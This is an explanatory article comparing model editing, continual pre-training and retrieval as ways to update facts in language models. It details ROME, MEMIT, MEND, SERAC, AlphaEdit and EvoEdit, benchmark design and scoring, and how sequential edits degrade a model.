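# Model editing and continual pre-training as ways to keep language models up to date

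## Outdated facts and two ways to update a model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many factual questions from what they learned in training. Some of those facts change after training ends, such as who governs a country or which club a footballer plays for. Model editing and continual pre-training are two ways to update a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Model editing changes individual facts inside the model, while continual pre-training resumes the original training on newer text. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have the software look up facts when a user asks a question, which researchers call retrieval.

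### How a model comes to hold facts

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers run an enormous body of text through the network and adjust the weights so that it predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. In *Towards Lifelong Learning of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) write the input as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ₋₁ and the target as the same text shifted by one token, x₂, x₃, …, xₙ. At every position, the training program changes the weights slightly to raise the probability the network gives to the actual next token.

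A language model learns facts by learning to predict text. News text from 2019 often repeats the words "President Donald Trump", and a network can predict the name well only if its weights somehow link the office to the man. *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) defines a model as knowing a fact if it correctly fills the gap in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___" without extra training for the task. The paper's experiments used T5, a Google model trained mainly on a web crawl from April 2019. Because the crawl predates the 2020 US election, no wording of the question will get the original T5 to name the winner.

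A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. None of these models can name, from its weights alone, a prime minister who came to power unexpectedly in September 2026. A model can already be months out of date when it is released. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, that model came out on 1 September 2026 with training data up to June. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company's newest data has moved forward about five months at a time. The dates do not show whether Anthropic trained a new network each time or continued training an old one.

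The obvious way to update a model is to train a new one from scratch on old and new text together. This is expensive because nearly all of the training repeats work already done. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) cites the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 to show the scale of current training. Jang and colleagues collected 168 million tokens of recent news, which they estimate is about 750 times smaller than the web crawl used to train T5. If a model were retrained on both the crawl and the news, more than 99 per cent of the computation would go to text the old model had already seen.

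Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) measured this repetition in *TiC-LM* by simulating updates from 2013 to 2024. Training seven models from scratch, roughly one every two years, took 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as updating a single model every month. Retraining also doesn't guarantee the right answer. Jang and colleagues point out that a model trained on old and new text together may still give the old answer, especially when there is much more old text, as when an outgoing president has years of mentions and the successor has only a few weeks of them.

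### Editing, further training and retrieval

If a model's training text ends in 2020, it doesn't cover Joe Biden replacing Donald Trump as president, and so as head of the US government, in January 2021. *Carpe Diem* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) also uses this example. Researchers write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, so (United States, head of government, Donald Trump) has to become (United States, head of government, Joe Biden). Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, stores facts in this form, which makes changes easy to count. Thede and colleagues compared Wikidata snapshots from February to July 2024 and obtained 506,035 question-answer pairs about changed or newly added facts.

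Model editing makes a small, targeted change to a model's weights, or to a memory stored alongside them, so that the model gives the new answer for a chosen triple. The user typically supplies a short prompt ("The head of the US government is") and the wanted answer. Answers to unrelated questions, such as who the French president is, should stay the same, a requirement known as locality. The field is also called knowledge editing, but authors disagree on how the two terms relate. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) treats knowledge editing as the most common kind of model editing, whereas *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) treats model editing as the kind of knowledge editing that alters weights.

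Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, often questions with their answers. A developer could write a few hundred questions about the Biden administration and train the model on them. Fine-tuning can also teach a model the form of an answer. Kim and colleagues, for instance, used 80,000 question-answer pairs about unchanged topics just to make their models reply in the expected format.

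In continual pre-training, the developer resumes next-word training on newer running text, in this case news reports and encyclopaedia articles from 2021, and nobody has to write out the triple. The model learns Biden's name as it learned Trump's, from many sentences that mention it in passing, and it also learns about the cabinet, the new laws and everything else in the articles. The amounts of text are large. For March 2023 alone, Kim and colleagues counted 337,868 changed Wikipedia articles, of which 61,176 remained after they dropped those with 500 characters or less of changed text.

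Any method that changes a model's weights can cause forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill. The model uses the same weights for many facts, so training it to name the new president can make previously correct answers wrong. The 2023 review *How Do Large Language Models Capture the Ever-changing World Knowledge?* by Zhang, Fang and colleagues warns of a "butterfly effect" from fine-tuning without constraints.

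Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. When somebody asks who leads the US government, the software fetches a recent document or a stored fact and adds it to the model's input, and the model takes the answer from there. Anthropic, for example, lists web search among the tools its models accept. Li and colleagues note that retrieval adds overhead to every answer, whereas continual pre-training changes the model itself and adds no overhead to its later answers. Retrieval also does not always work. Jang and colleagues cite studies from 2021 in which models still produced false answers when the updated text was in their input.

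### What an update has to achieve

Updating a model involves more than putting in a new name. Jang and colleagues compared the text a model learns first with the newer text it learns later, and from this set out three goals for what they call continual knowledge learning. They then wrote fill-in-the-blank sentences to test each goal.

| Goal | Which facts it covers | Example for a model trained on text from 2019 | Test sentences |
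|---|---|---|---|
| Keep what is still true | Facts in the old text that the new text cannot contradict | Barack Obama was born in Honolulu | 17,474 |
| Replace what has changed | Facts on which old and new text conflict | The US president is Donald Trump | 924 |
| Add what is new | Facts found only in the new text | Joe Biden won the 2020 election | 797 |

An overwrite replaces an answer the model already gives, while an addition teaches it a fact for which it had no answer. A single handover of power requires both, and it also tests whether the model retains facts that should not change. Jang and colleagues count any fact with a fixed date as permanent, so the model must retain "Donald Trump was president in 2018" after it learns that Biden has taken office. A method that replaced Trump's name with Biden's everywhere would update the current answer but corrupt permanent facts like this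 one.

Because an update can buy new facts with old ones, Jang and colleagues proposed a ratio to measure the exchange. They call it FUAR, and for a single round of updating it comes to

FUAR = F / (U + A)

where F is the score lost on facts to keep, U the score gained on facts to replace and A the score gained on facts to add. Any negative value counts as zero. A model that lost 3 points on old facts, gained 2 on replaced ones and gained 4 on new ones would have a FUAR of 0.5. Zero means no forgetting, and 1 means that losses equal gains. Jang and colleagues describe the value as the number of old facts lost for each one gained, which holds only in a relative sense: a percentage point covers about 175 sentences in the test of old facts and about 8 in the test of new ones.

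Kim and colleagues kept the same division in their benchmark (a standard set of test questions), built from monthly versions of Wikipedia. For every replaced fact, they scored both the outdated answer and the current one. Ideally, the outdated answer's score falls to nearly zero.

### Three charges against model editing

Critics say that studies of model editing test too few updates in a row, that they change known facts but seldom add new ones, and that editing happens only after pre-training. Kim and colleagues make all three criticisms in a short passage on related work. Their benchmark is for continual pre-training, an alternative to editing, and they ran no editing method on it, so the criticisms rest on their reading of the literature as of 2023. In their experiments, continual pre-training had trouble replacing outdated answers.

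**Too few updates in a row.** Kim and colleagues object that editing studies overlook cases with "more than 2 update steps". The difference is easiest to see in the notation of *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (2025), where f is the original model and qₜ and aₜ are the question and answer of edit number t. In single editing, every edit starts afresh from the original:

fₜ = Edit(f, qₜ, aₜ)

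In sequential editing, each edit starts from the model that the last one left behind:

fₜ = Edit(fₜ₋₁, qₜ, aₜ)

For example, the US presidency passed from Trump to Biden in 2021 and back to Trump in 2025. A test of single edits checks each change on an unedited copy of the model. In a deployed model, the second change has to work on top of the first and every other edit made in the four years between.

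Thede and colleagues also criticise the size and realism of the tests. They count 20,000 items in CounterFact, a widely used collection of edits, 1,000 in zsRE and 600 in SelfCheckGPT, and they object that such collections are synthetic and predate the knowledge cutoffs of modern models. A large test does not necessarily involve successive rounds of editing, since an editing method can apply thousands of edits in one joint calculation. Their own benchmark is both large and sequential, with half a million questions in eight steps, and on it retrieval and continual fine-tuning could outperform the editing methods.

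Kim and colleagues' complaint about sequences is now partly out of date as a description of the field, and it was already too broad when they made it. The review by Zhang and colleagues, also from 2023, discusses continual knowledge editing and describes a method by Hartvigsen and colleagues that can edit a model thousands of times in a row. A year later, Zheng and colleagues distinguished earlier editing work from newer work on continual and sequential editing. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) specifies that, after a sequence of edits, the final model must still give the wanted answer for every edit from every earlier round, even when the question is reworded, and must match the original model on everything that wasn't edited.

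*Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (2025) calls single editing the traditional setting and describes sequential tests as frequent. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026), a study of models that handle both text and images, covers sequential editing in its basic introduction to the field. It explains that long sequences are harder because small unintended changes accumulate, later edits can partly undo earlier ones, and a method that takes in new facts quickly may do so at the expense of old ones.

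Kim and colleagues criticize editing research for mostly updating knowledge the model already has and paying less attention to entirely new information. Biden is an easy case. His name appears often in text up to 2020, as a senator, a vice-president and a candidate, so for a model trained on that text, the edit only has to connect a familiar name to a familiar office. A minister with no public life before 2021 is harder to add, because the model has no knowledge of the person to connect to the office. Thede and colleagues have since tested changed and newly added facts in the same set of updates.

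**Acting only after pre-training.** Kim and colleagues write that editing updates knowledge at the fine-tuning stage, whereas continual pre-training can take in large amounts of it and is closer to real conditions. Continual pre-training also starts from a pre-trained model, so timing alone cannot count against editing. The remaining objections are that editing uses short prompts rather than running text and, above all, that it handles less material.

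Other researchers agree with Kim and colleagues about volume. Zhang and colleagues doubt that small-scale edits are an efficient way to adapt a model to a new field such as law or medicine. A change of president fits into one triple, but a revised tax code would need a great many, along with the reasoning that connects them. Wang and colleagues also rate model editing as unsuitable for large-scale data and specialist fields. In the same comparison, they rate continual learning, which includes continual pre-training, as weak on precise control and computational efficiency, where editing does well.

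## How a single fact is edited and how the edit is tested

Model editing is precise because it changes a small, known part of the network. In a popular approach called locate-then-edit, researchers find the layers where a model recalls facts, then calculate a change to the weights there. ROME, which changes one fact, and MEMIT, which changes thousands in a single calculation, established this approach in 2022.

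### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and the output of each is added to the hidden state. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, or MLP, handles each token separately. One weight matrix expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, and a second turns that list into the MLP's output.

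*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) tested which of these parts matter for facts by running GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. The second added random noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. The third kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the normal run. Across 1,000 facts, restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of the lost percentage points. The feed-forward parts accounted for much more of this effect than attention did (6.6 points against 1.6).

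Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the network processes the end of the subject's name. Their edits worked best at about the same place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) questions this link, and its subtitle reports "surprising differences" between locating facts this way and editing them.

### Changing one fact with ROME

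ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, treats the second feed-forward matrix of one middle layer, W, as a store of key-value pairs. The input to W is a key k, a list of numbers that represents the subject. The output Wk is a value v, which represents the information the layer stores about that subject. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value has 1,600, so W holds about ten million of the model's 1.5 billion weights.

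Suppose a developer wants the model to name Joe Biden as head of the US government. The edit takes three steps:

1. **Find the key.** ROME runs short texts ending in "United States" through the model and records the input to W at the last token of the name. It averages the results over different openings, because the words before a name alter its hidden state. The average is the key k\*.
2. **Find the new value.** ROME searches for an output v\* that would make the model complete the prompt with "Joe Biden" if the layer produced it at that token. The search uses gradient descent, the gradual adjustment that also trains networks, but here it adjusts only the 1,600 numbers of v\* and leaves the weights alone.
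3. **Insert the pair.** ROME changes W so that k\* now gives v\*, while disturbing the other pairs in the store as little as possible.

The key in step 1 represents the United States as a whole, so its new value must also preserve the layer's other information about the country. The search in step 2 therefore also penalises changes in how the model continues the neutral prompt "United States is a". The penalty doesn't always prevent such changes. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the edited model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

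Step 3 is a least-squares problem with one strict condition:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

Here Ŵ is the new matrix, K is a matrix with the old keys as its columns, V holds the old values in the same order, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared errors. The problem has an exact solution, so this step needs no training:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is KKᵀ, which summarises how the old keys vary and overlap. The superscript ᵀ means transpose, which turns columns into rows, and ⁻¹ means the inverse of a matrix. The change to W is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a rank-one matrix.

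The formula also shows why an edit can leak to other subjects. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction on the right equals 1 for the edited subject and 0 for a key that has nothing in common with it. If the fraction were 0.2 for Canada's key, Canada would receive a fifth of the change intended for the United States. Subjects that resemble the edited one are therefore most at risk of unintended changes.

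A ROME edit takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL. It works in only one direction, so after an edit to "The head of the US government is", the prompt "Joe Biden is the head of" needs a separate edit.

### Changing many facts at once with MEMIT

ROME's strict condition covers one new pair. To handle large batches, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced the condition with a second sum of squared errors. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) therefore treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, which balances preserving old pairs against memorising new ones. In the notation of Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, slightly simplified, MEMIT chooses the Ŵ that minimises

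λ‖ŴK₀ − W₀K₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖²

- W₀ is the matrix before the edit and Ŵ the matrix after it.
- K₀ is a matrix of sampled old keys, one per column, so W₀K₀ holds the values they give before the edit.
- K₁ holds the keys of the facts to edit, and V₁ the new values wanted for them.
- λ is a number that sets how much the old pairs count relative to the new ones.

The solution follows from ordinary calculus. Write Ŵ = W₀ + Δ, where Δ is the change, and set the derivative of the objective to zero. Collecting the terms that contain Δ gives Δ(λK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (V₁ − W₀K₁)K₁ᵀ, and so

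Δ = (V₁ − W₀K₁) K₁ᵀ (λK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The bracket V₁ − W₀K₁ is the difference between the target values and the values the old weights produce. If the old weights already produce the target values, this difference is zero and the weights don't change. The inverse on the right reduces the change along directions in which the old keys are concentrated.

ROME forces the new key to give exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT moves the output only part of the way there. For a single edit with key k, that part is the fraction s/(1 + s), where s = kᵀ(λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹k. If s is 9, the layer makes 90 per cent of the requested change. A larger λ lowers s, which protects old facts but weakens new ones. Meng and colleagues measured this trade-off on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They also found that ROME's edits held up better under rewording when there were few edits, probably because ROME requires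 the exact value.

MEMIT reduces the difference by spreading each edit over several layers, from layer 3 to layer 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After each step, MEMIT runs the prompts through the model again because changing one layer alters the inputs to all later ones.

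According to Meng and colleagues, earlier methods had handled at most 75 edits, whereas MEMIT made 10,000 in one batch. They also tried a realistic update by adding the governors, senators and members of Congress who won in the US elections of 8 November 2022 to GPT-J as triples. They reported success on 100 per cent of the edited prompts and 94 per cent of the paraphrases.

### The cost of sampling old keys

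Nobody can read the old keys out of a trained model, so both methods estimate them by running ordinary text through it and recording the inputs to W. This has to happen once per model, before the first edit. Gupta and colleagues report that the standard MEMIT procedure records about 44 million vectors for each edited layer, which takes 36 hours for GPT-J and about 40 for Llama-2-7B on a single graphics processor. (The ROME paper describes a much smaller sample of 100,000 vectors from Wikipedia.)

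Most of this work is unnecessary. The formula uses the old keys only through K₀K₀ᵀ, a square table with as many rows as a key has numbers, which is 16,384 for GPT-J. The inverse in the formula exists only if the old and new keys together include at least that many independent vectors. Gupta and colleagues found that using this minimum made the edits worse, but that twice the minimum, or about 32,000 vectors, nearly matched the full calculation on GPT-J. Llama-2-7B needed about ten times its minimum to match it reliably, which is roughly 0.25 per cent of the original 44 million vectors. Their headline figure is "less than 0.3%", but they recommend ten times the minimum as a general setting, which stays under 0.4 per cent for the models they tested. A developer can then start editing a new model within minutes. Gupta and colleagues tested single edits and batches, and left sequential editing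 to later work.

### Learned editors and added memories

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEND, which trains small extra networks to make the edits instead of using a formula for the weight change. Fine-tuning on one question and answer produces a gradient, a list of proposed changes to the weights. Applying it directly tends to overfit, so the model learns the exact question but misses rewordings of it and changes unrelated answers. MEND's networks learn to turn this gradient into a better one. Their training rewards edits that also work on a rephrased question and penalises any change in the model's output on an unrelated one.

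The gradient for a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix has 100 million entries, too many to feed into a small network. But for a single token, the gradient is one column multiplied by one row, so MEND takes only those two lists of 10,000 numbers each as input. Mitchell and colleagues could train the editor in less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with over 10 billion weights.

In one example, an edit changed a small model's answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" from Theresa May to Boris Johnson. The model then also answered "Who is the UK PM?" correctly and still named Narendra Modi as India's prime minister. In another example, an edit to the model's answer about the president of Mexico also made it name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as vice-president. MEND's success rate fell from 98 per cent for one edit to 67 per cent for 125 edits at once.

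*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes SERAC, a system that leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores each edit as text, for example "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". When a question arrives, a small classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit is relevant to it. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second small model answers using the question and that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers. This is close to retrieval, except that a separate model writes the answer when an edit applies.

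GRACE (2023) and WISE (2024) add a memory to the network itself. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classes both as methods that add trainable parts for new knowledge and preserve the pre-trained weights. GRACE stores its edits as separate key–value pairs. This protects unrelated answers well, but the edits generalise poorly. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GRACE never scored above about 42 per cent on reworded questions, even under the scoring rules most favourable to editing.

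### How researchers test an edit

After an edit, most studies check whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit (reliability or efficacy), whether it also does so when the prompt is worded differently (generalisation), and whether its answers to unrelated prompts stay the same (locality, which some papers call specificity).

Most of the test items come from two collections, zsRE and CounterFact. zsRE is a set of questions and answers originally built for another task. The ROME and MEMIT studies each took 10,000 items from it; Thede and colleagues' figure of 1,000 refers to a smaller selection. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact for the ROME study, with 21,919 records about 20,391 subjects.

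| Test | Item from zsRE | Item from CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | What year was Panzer 58 commissioned? (1958) | The headquarters of Gazi University is in (Glasgow) |
| Paraphrase | What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58? (1958) | Gazi University is headquartered in (Glasgow) |
| Locality | When did the wave hill walk off end (16 August 1975) | Agricultural Bank is headquartered in (Ankara) |

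The new answers in CounterFact are always false, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* also notes. Meng and colleagues chose false facts because a model might already assign a high probability to a true answer, which would make an edit look more successful than it was. Gazi University, for example, is in Ankara, so a model is unlikely to place it in Glasgow before being edited to do so.

They also made the locality test harder. zsRE's unrelated questions can be about any subject, so editing a fact about a Swiss tank is unlikely to affect them. CounterFact's questions are about subjects that share the old answer, such as other organisations with headquarters in Ankara, to which the edit is most likely to leak.

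The difference is clear in the results for GPT-2 XL. On zsRE, every method tested kept accuracy on unrelated questions within about one point of the unedited model's. On CounterFact, the unedited model preferred the correct answer for 78.1 per cent of the neighbouring subjects. That share fell to 75.4 per cent after ROME edits and to 40.4 per cent after plain fine-tuning, although both methods succeeded on practically every edited prompt. ROME succeeded on 96.4 per cent of the paraphrases and fine-tuning on 87.9 per cent.

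When MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in one batch, the edits succeeded on 98.9 per cent of the edited prompts and 88.6 per cent of the paraphrases. The model preferred the correct answer for neighbouring subjects 73.7 per cent of the time, down from 83.5 per cent before the edits. This was a larger drop than ROME's single edits caused on GPT-2 XL.

"Success" has a weak meaning in these CounterFact figures. An edit passes if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one:

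P(new answer) > P(old answer)

The edit would still pass if the model gave Glasgow a probability of 2 per cent, Ankara 1 per cent and Istanbul 30 per cent. The election figures for MEMIT come from the same kind of score. zsRE is stricter because the new answer must be the model's top prediction.

### Why single overwrites became the standard test

Kim and colleagues' complaints about short sequences and too few new facts both stem from this design. ROME's formula inserts one pair, and Meng and colleagues describe the method as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not for large-scale updates. Mitchell and colleagues likewise define the editing problem in terms of a single question and its desired answer, and their two examples of sequential editing contain two edits each. Making one edit on a fresh copy of the model is the cleanest way to test whether facts sit in a particular layer.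 But a developer who needs to keep a model current has to know how it performs after many edits, and Yang and colleagues found most methods nearly unusable after a thousand.

MEMIT applies its batch of 10,000 edits in a single step, so its result does not show how well a model handles successive edits. A batch also cannot contain conflicting edits, which give different objects for the same subject and relation. For example, the US presidency changing from Trump to Biden and back to Trump could not be entered in one batch.

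CounterFact favours overwrites even more directly. Every record needs an old answer, because the score compares the new answer's probability with the old one's, and the locality prompts use other subjects that share the old answer. A fact about a minister who was unknown before 2021 has no old answer, so it doesn't fit the format. The editing methods have a similar bias, because they look up a key for a subject the model is already supposed to recognise.

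The criticism about additions applies less clearly to zsRE. GPT-2 XL answered 22.2 per cent of the questions correctly before editing, so most of the edits in the ROME study taught the model an answer it had not given. Meng and colleagues describe zsRE as a test of adding correct information. But a language model gives some answer to any prompt, and the scores don't show whether a wrong answer was firmly held or a guess about an unfamiliar subject. Some studies also allowed false answers, as when Mitchell and colleagues sampled plausible ones from another model's predictions.

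### Inflated scores

Even for single overwrites, the usual tests make editing look much better than it is. Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering collections. One question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the expected answer is "Horacio Coppola". They edited Llama-2-7b-chat only on questions it had answered wrongly, one edit at a time, and checked the answers much as they would for any question-answering system. Averaged over six methods, the edited models got 38.5 per cent right, while earlier studies had reported around 96 per cent.

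The new questions explain little of the gap. Across three models, average scores on the edited questions were about 96 per cent on zsRE, CounterFact and QAEdit alike under the usual editing tests. Under the realistic test they fell to 43.8, 55.7 and 38.9 per cent. Yang and colleagues changed four things:

- **The input.** Editing studies repeat the bare prompt used for the edit. The realistic test puts instructions in front of the question, as an application would.
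- **The way the model produces its answer.** Editing studies use teacher forcing: when they check the second word of "Horacio Coppola", they give the model the correct first word, whatever it would have written itself. In the realistic test the model continues from its own words, so one early mistake can spoil the rest.
- **The end of the answer.** Editing studies cut the output to the length of the correct answer. The realistic test lets the model continue until it stops by itself.
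- **The marking.** Editing studies count the share of matching tokens, which gives partial credit to wrong answers. In the realistic test another language model marks the whole answer right or wrong.

To separate the effects, the researchers ran controlled comparisons on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table shows how the scores fall as realistic conditions are added one at a time. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

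| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| With instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Whole answer marked right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

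For every method except GRACE, the biggest drop comes at the end, when the model has to stop by itself. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another correctly answered a question about April Fools' Day with 1 April, then added that it ends at noon on 2 April. In such cases the edit stored the fact, but the extra text spoiled the answer. The share of facts that the edits stored is therefore probably higher than 38.5 per cent, but the 38.5 per cent is the relevant figure for a deployed chatbot because it measures how often a user would get an acceptable answer.

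The realistic test also changes the ranking. Under the usual test, nearly every method looks almost perfect, and GRACE and WISE, the newest of the six, look as good as any. Under the realistic test on QAEdit with Llama-2-7b-chat, FT-M scored highest at 61.1 per cent, followed by ROME (58.5), MEMIT (55.2), MEND (33.3), WISE (21.6) and GRACE (1.2). Yang and colleagues write that GRACE and WISE both fall below 5 per cent, but their figures support this only for GRACE's score on the edited questions. WISE reached 52.1 per cent on CounterFact with the same model.

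Their study covers six methods and models of 7 to 8 billion weights, so it doesn't establish how newer editors or much larger models would do. It does show that a published score means little unless the reader knows how the researchers measured it. Lenient scoring has continued since then. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) reports that up to about 92 per cent of its text edits succeeded, and it counts an edit as successful if the model's most likely next token matches the first token of the new answer.

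## What happens when many edits are applied in sequence

Kim and colleagues' criticism that editing studies test too few updates in a row applies to two situations. In one, each edit concerns a different fact (a new minister, a footballer's transfer, a company's new headquarters), and the model has to retain them all. In the other, a single fact keeps changing, such as who is US president, and the model has to replace its old answer each time. Most research on sequential editing deals with different facts, and a method that handles these can still fail when one fact changes repeatedly.

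### Why one edit disturbs another

A ROME edit leaks to any key that overlaps with the edited one. In a sequence, this leak can undo an earlier edit.

Suppose each key has only two numbers and the layer's output is a single number. The matrix W is then a row of two weights, which start at (0, 0). A positive output makes the model answer "Glasgow" and a negative one "Ankara". Two universities have the keys

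k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.8, 0.6)

Both keys have length 1, and their overlap is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. If the model's old keys are spread evenly in all directions, ROME adds (v − Wk)kᵀ to the weight matrix W, where k is the key being edited and v is the wanted output.

1. **First edit.** The first university should be in Glasgow, so its output should be 1. It is currently 0. The edit adds 1 × (1, 0), and W becomes (1, 0).
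2. **Second edit.** The second university should be in Ankara, so its output should be −1. After the first edit it is 0.8, so the edit has to move it by −1.8. It adds −1.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−1.44, −1.08), and W becomes (−0.44, −1.08).

The second university now has the right output, −1. But the first university's output has fallen from 1 to −0.44, so the model places both in Ankara. The second edit changed the second university's output by −1.8 and the first's by −1.44, which is 80 per cent as much, the same proportion as the overlap between the keys.

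The two facts are compatible, since the weights (1, −3) give exactly 1 for the first key and −1 for the second. A joint calculation would find these weights. The second edit spoiled the first because its formula did not include the first.

Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of interference in Llama-3-8B in *EvoEdit*. They made 100 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit, an editor designed to limit such damage, and continued one edit at a time until they reached 2,000. By then, accuracy on the first 100 facts had dropped by 53 per cent for the edited prompts and by 34 per cent for paraphrases.

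### What goes wrong inside the model

Interference explains why a model loses earlier edits. Long sequences of edits can also damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts, and researchers have proposed several causes.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, tracked the norm of the edited matrices in Llama-3-8B. The norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, measures the matrix's overall size. Over 10,000 edits, it grew to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and to about twice its original value with AlphaEdit, while the matrices in neighbouring layers stayed the same.

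A transformer adds every layer's output to the hidden state, so a few very large outputs can outweigh the others. In the unedited model, layer 8 contributed about 1 per cent of the total size of these outputs. After the edits, it contributed 7 per cent with AlphaEdit and almost 40 per cent with MEMIT. MEMIT's five edited layers together contributed 85 per cent. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking". The edits succeed partly because the edited layers outweigh the rest of the network, but other tasks depend on what the rest of the network computes.

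Editing methods tend to overfit to the edited facts, because the search for a new value usually continues long after the wanted answer has become the model's first choice. Gupta and colleagues found that an unedited Llama-3-8B assigned an average probability of 49 per cent to facts it could already recall. Edited facts reached 77 per cent with MEMIT, 75 per cent with AlphaEdit and 99 per cent with EMMET, a version of ROME that handles batches. Raising probabilities this high changes the weights more than storing the facts requires.

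**A worsening condition number.** A matrix's condition number is the most it stretches any input divided by the least. When it is high, a small disturbance can change the result greatly. The two keys in the example form a matrix with a condition number of 3. If the second key were (0.99, 0.14), the condition number would be about 14, and the weights that satisfy both edits would be about (1, −14). Fitting different answers to nearly identical keys therefore requires very large weights.

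PRUNE, an editing add-on by Ma and colleagues, limits the condition number of the edited matrix. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested PRUNE and three similar add-ons on a version of AlphaEdit that ignores earlier edits. All four delayed the collapse by only a few hundred edits, so limiting the condition number does not by itself prevent it.

**Accumulated noise.** Every edit is approximate. The editor uses a sample in place of all the old keys, stops searching for the new value before finding an exact answer, and measures the key in a model that earlier edits have already changed. In *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) think these cumulative errors are probably why edited models lose general abilities. Even tiny errors add up. If 10,000 later edits each moved an answer by 0.01 in a random direction,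 the typical total shift would be 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, as large as the first edit in the example.

### Protecting old keys

AlphaEdit, introduced by Fang and colleagues in 2024, restricts each edit to directions that the model's old keys hardly use. It multiplies the weight change Δ by a projection matrix P, chosen so that PK₀ is close to zero, where K₀ holds the old keys. The old keys then give almost the same values as before:

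(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

To find P, AlphaEdit splits K₀K₀ᵀ into directions and keeps those along which the old keys have almost no component. In the two-key example, protecting the first university means keeping only the second coordinate. The second edit then adds (0, −3) instead of (−1.44, −1.08) and directly reaches the joint solution (1, −3).

AlphaEdit computes the projection P only once, from the unedited model, so it doesn't protect facts added by later edits. EvoEdit updates P after every batch by removing the directions that the new keys occupy. When Lyu and colleagues repeated their test on the first 100 facts with EvoEdit, accuracy dropped by 2 per cent on the edited prompts and 7 per cent on paraphrases. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, EvoEdit scored 98.3 per cent on the edited prompts and AlphaEdit 66.8 per cent.

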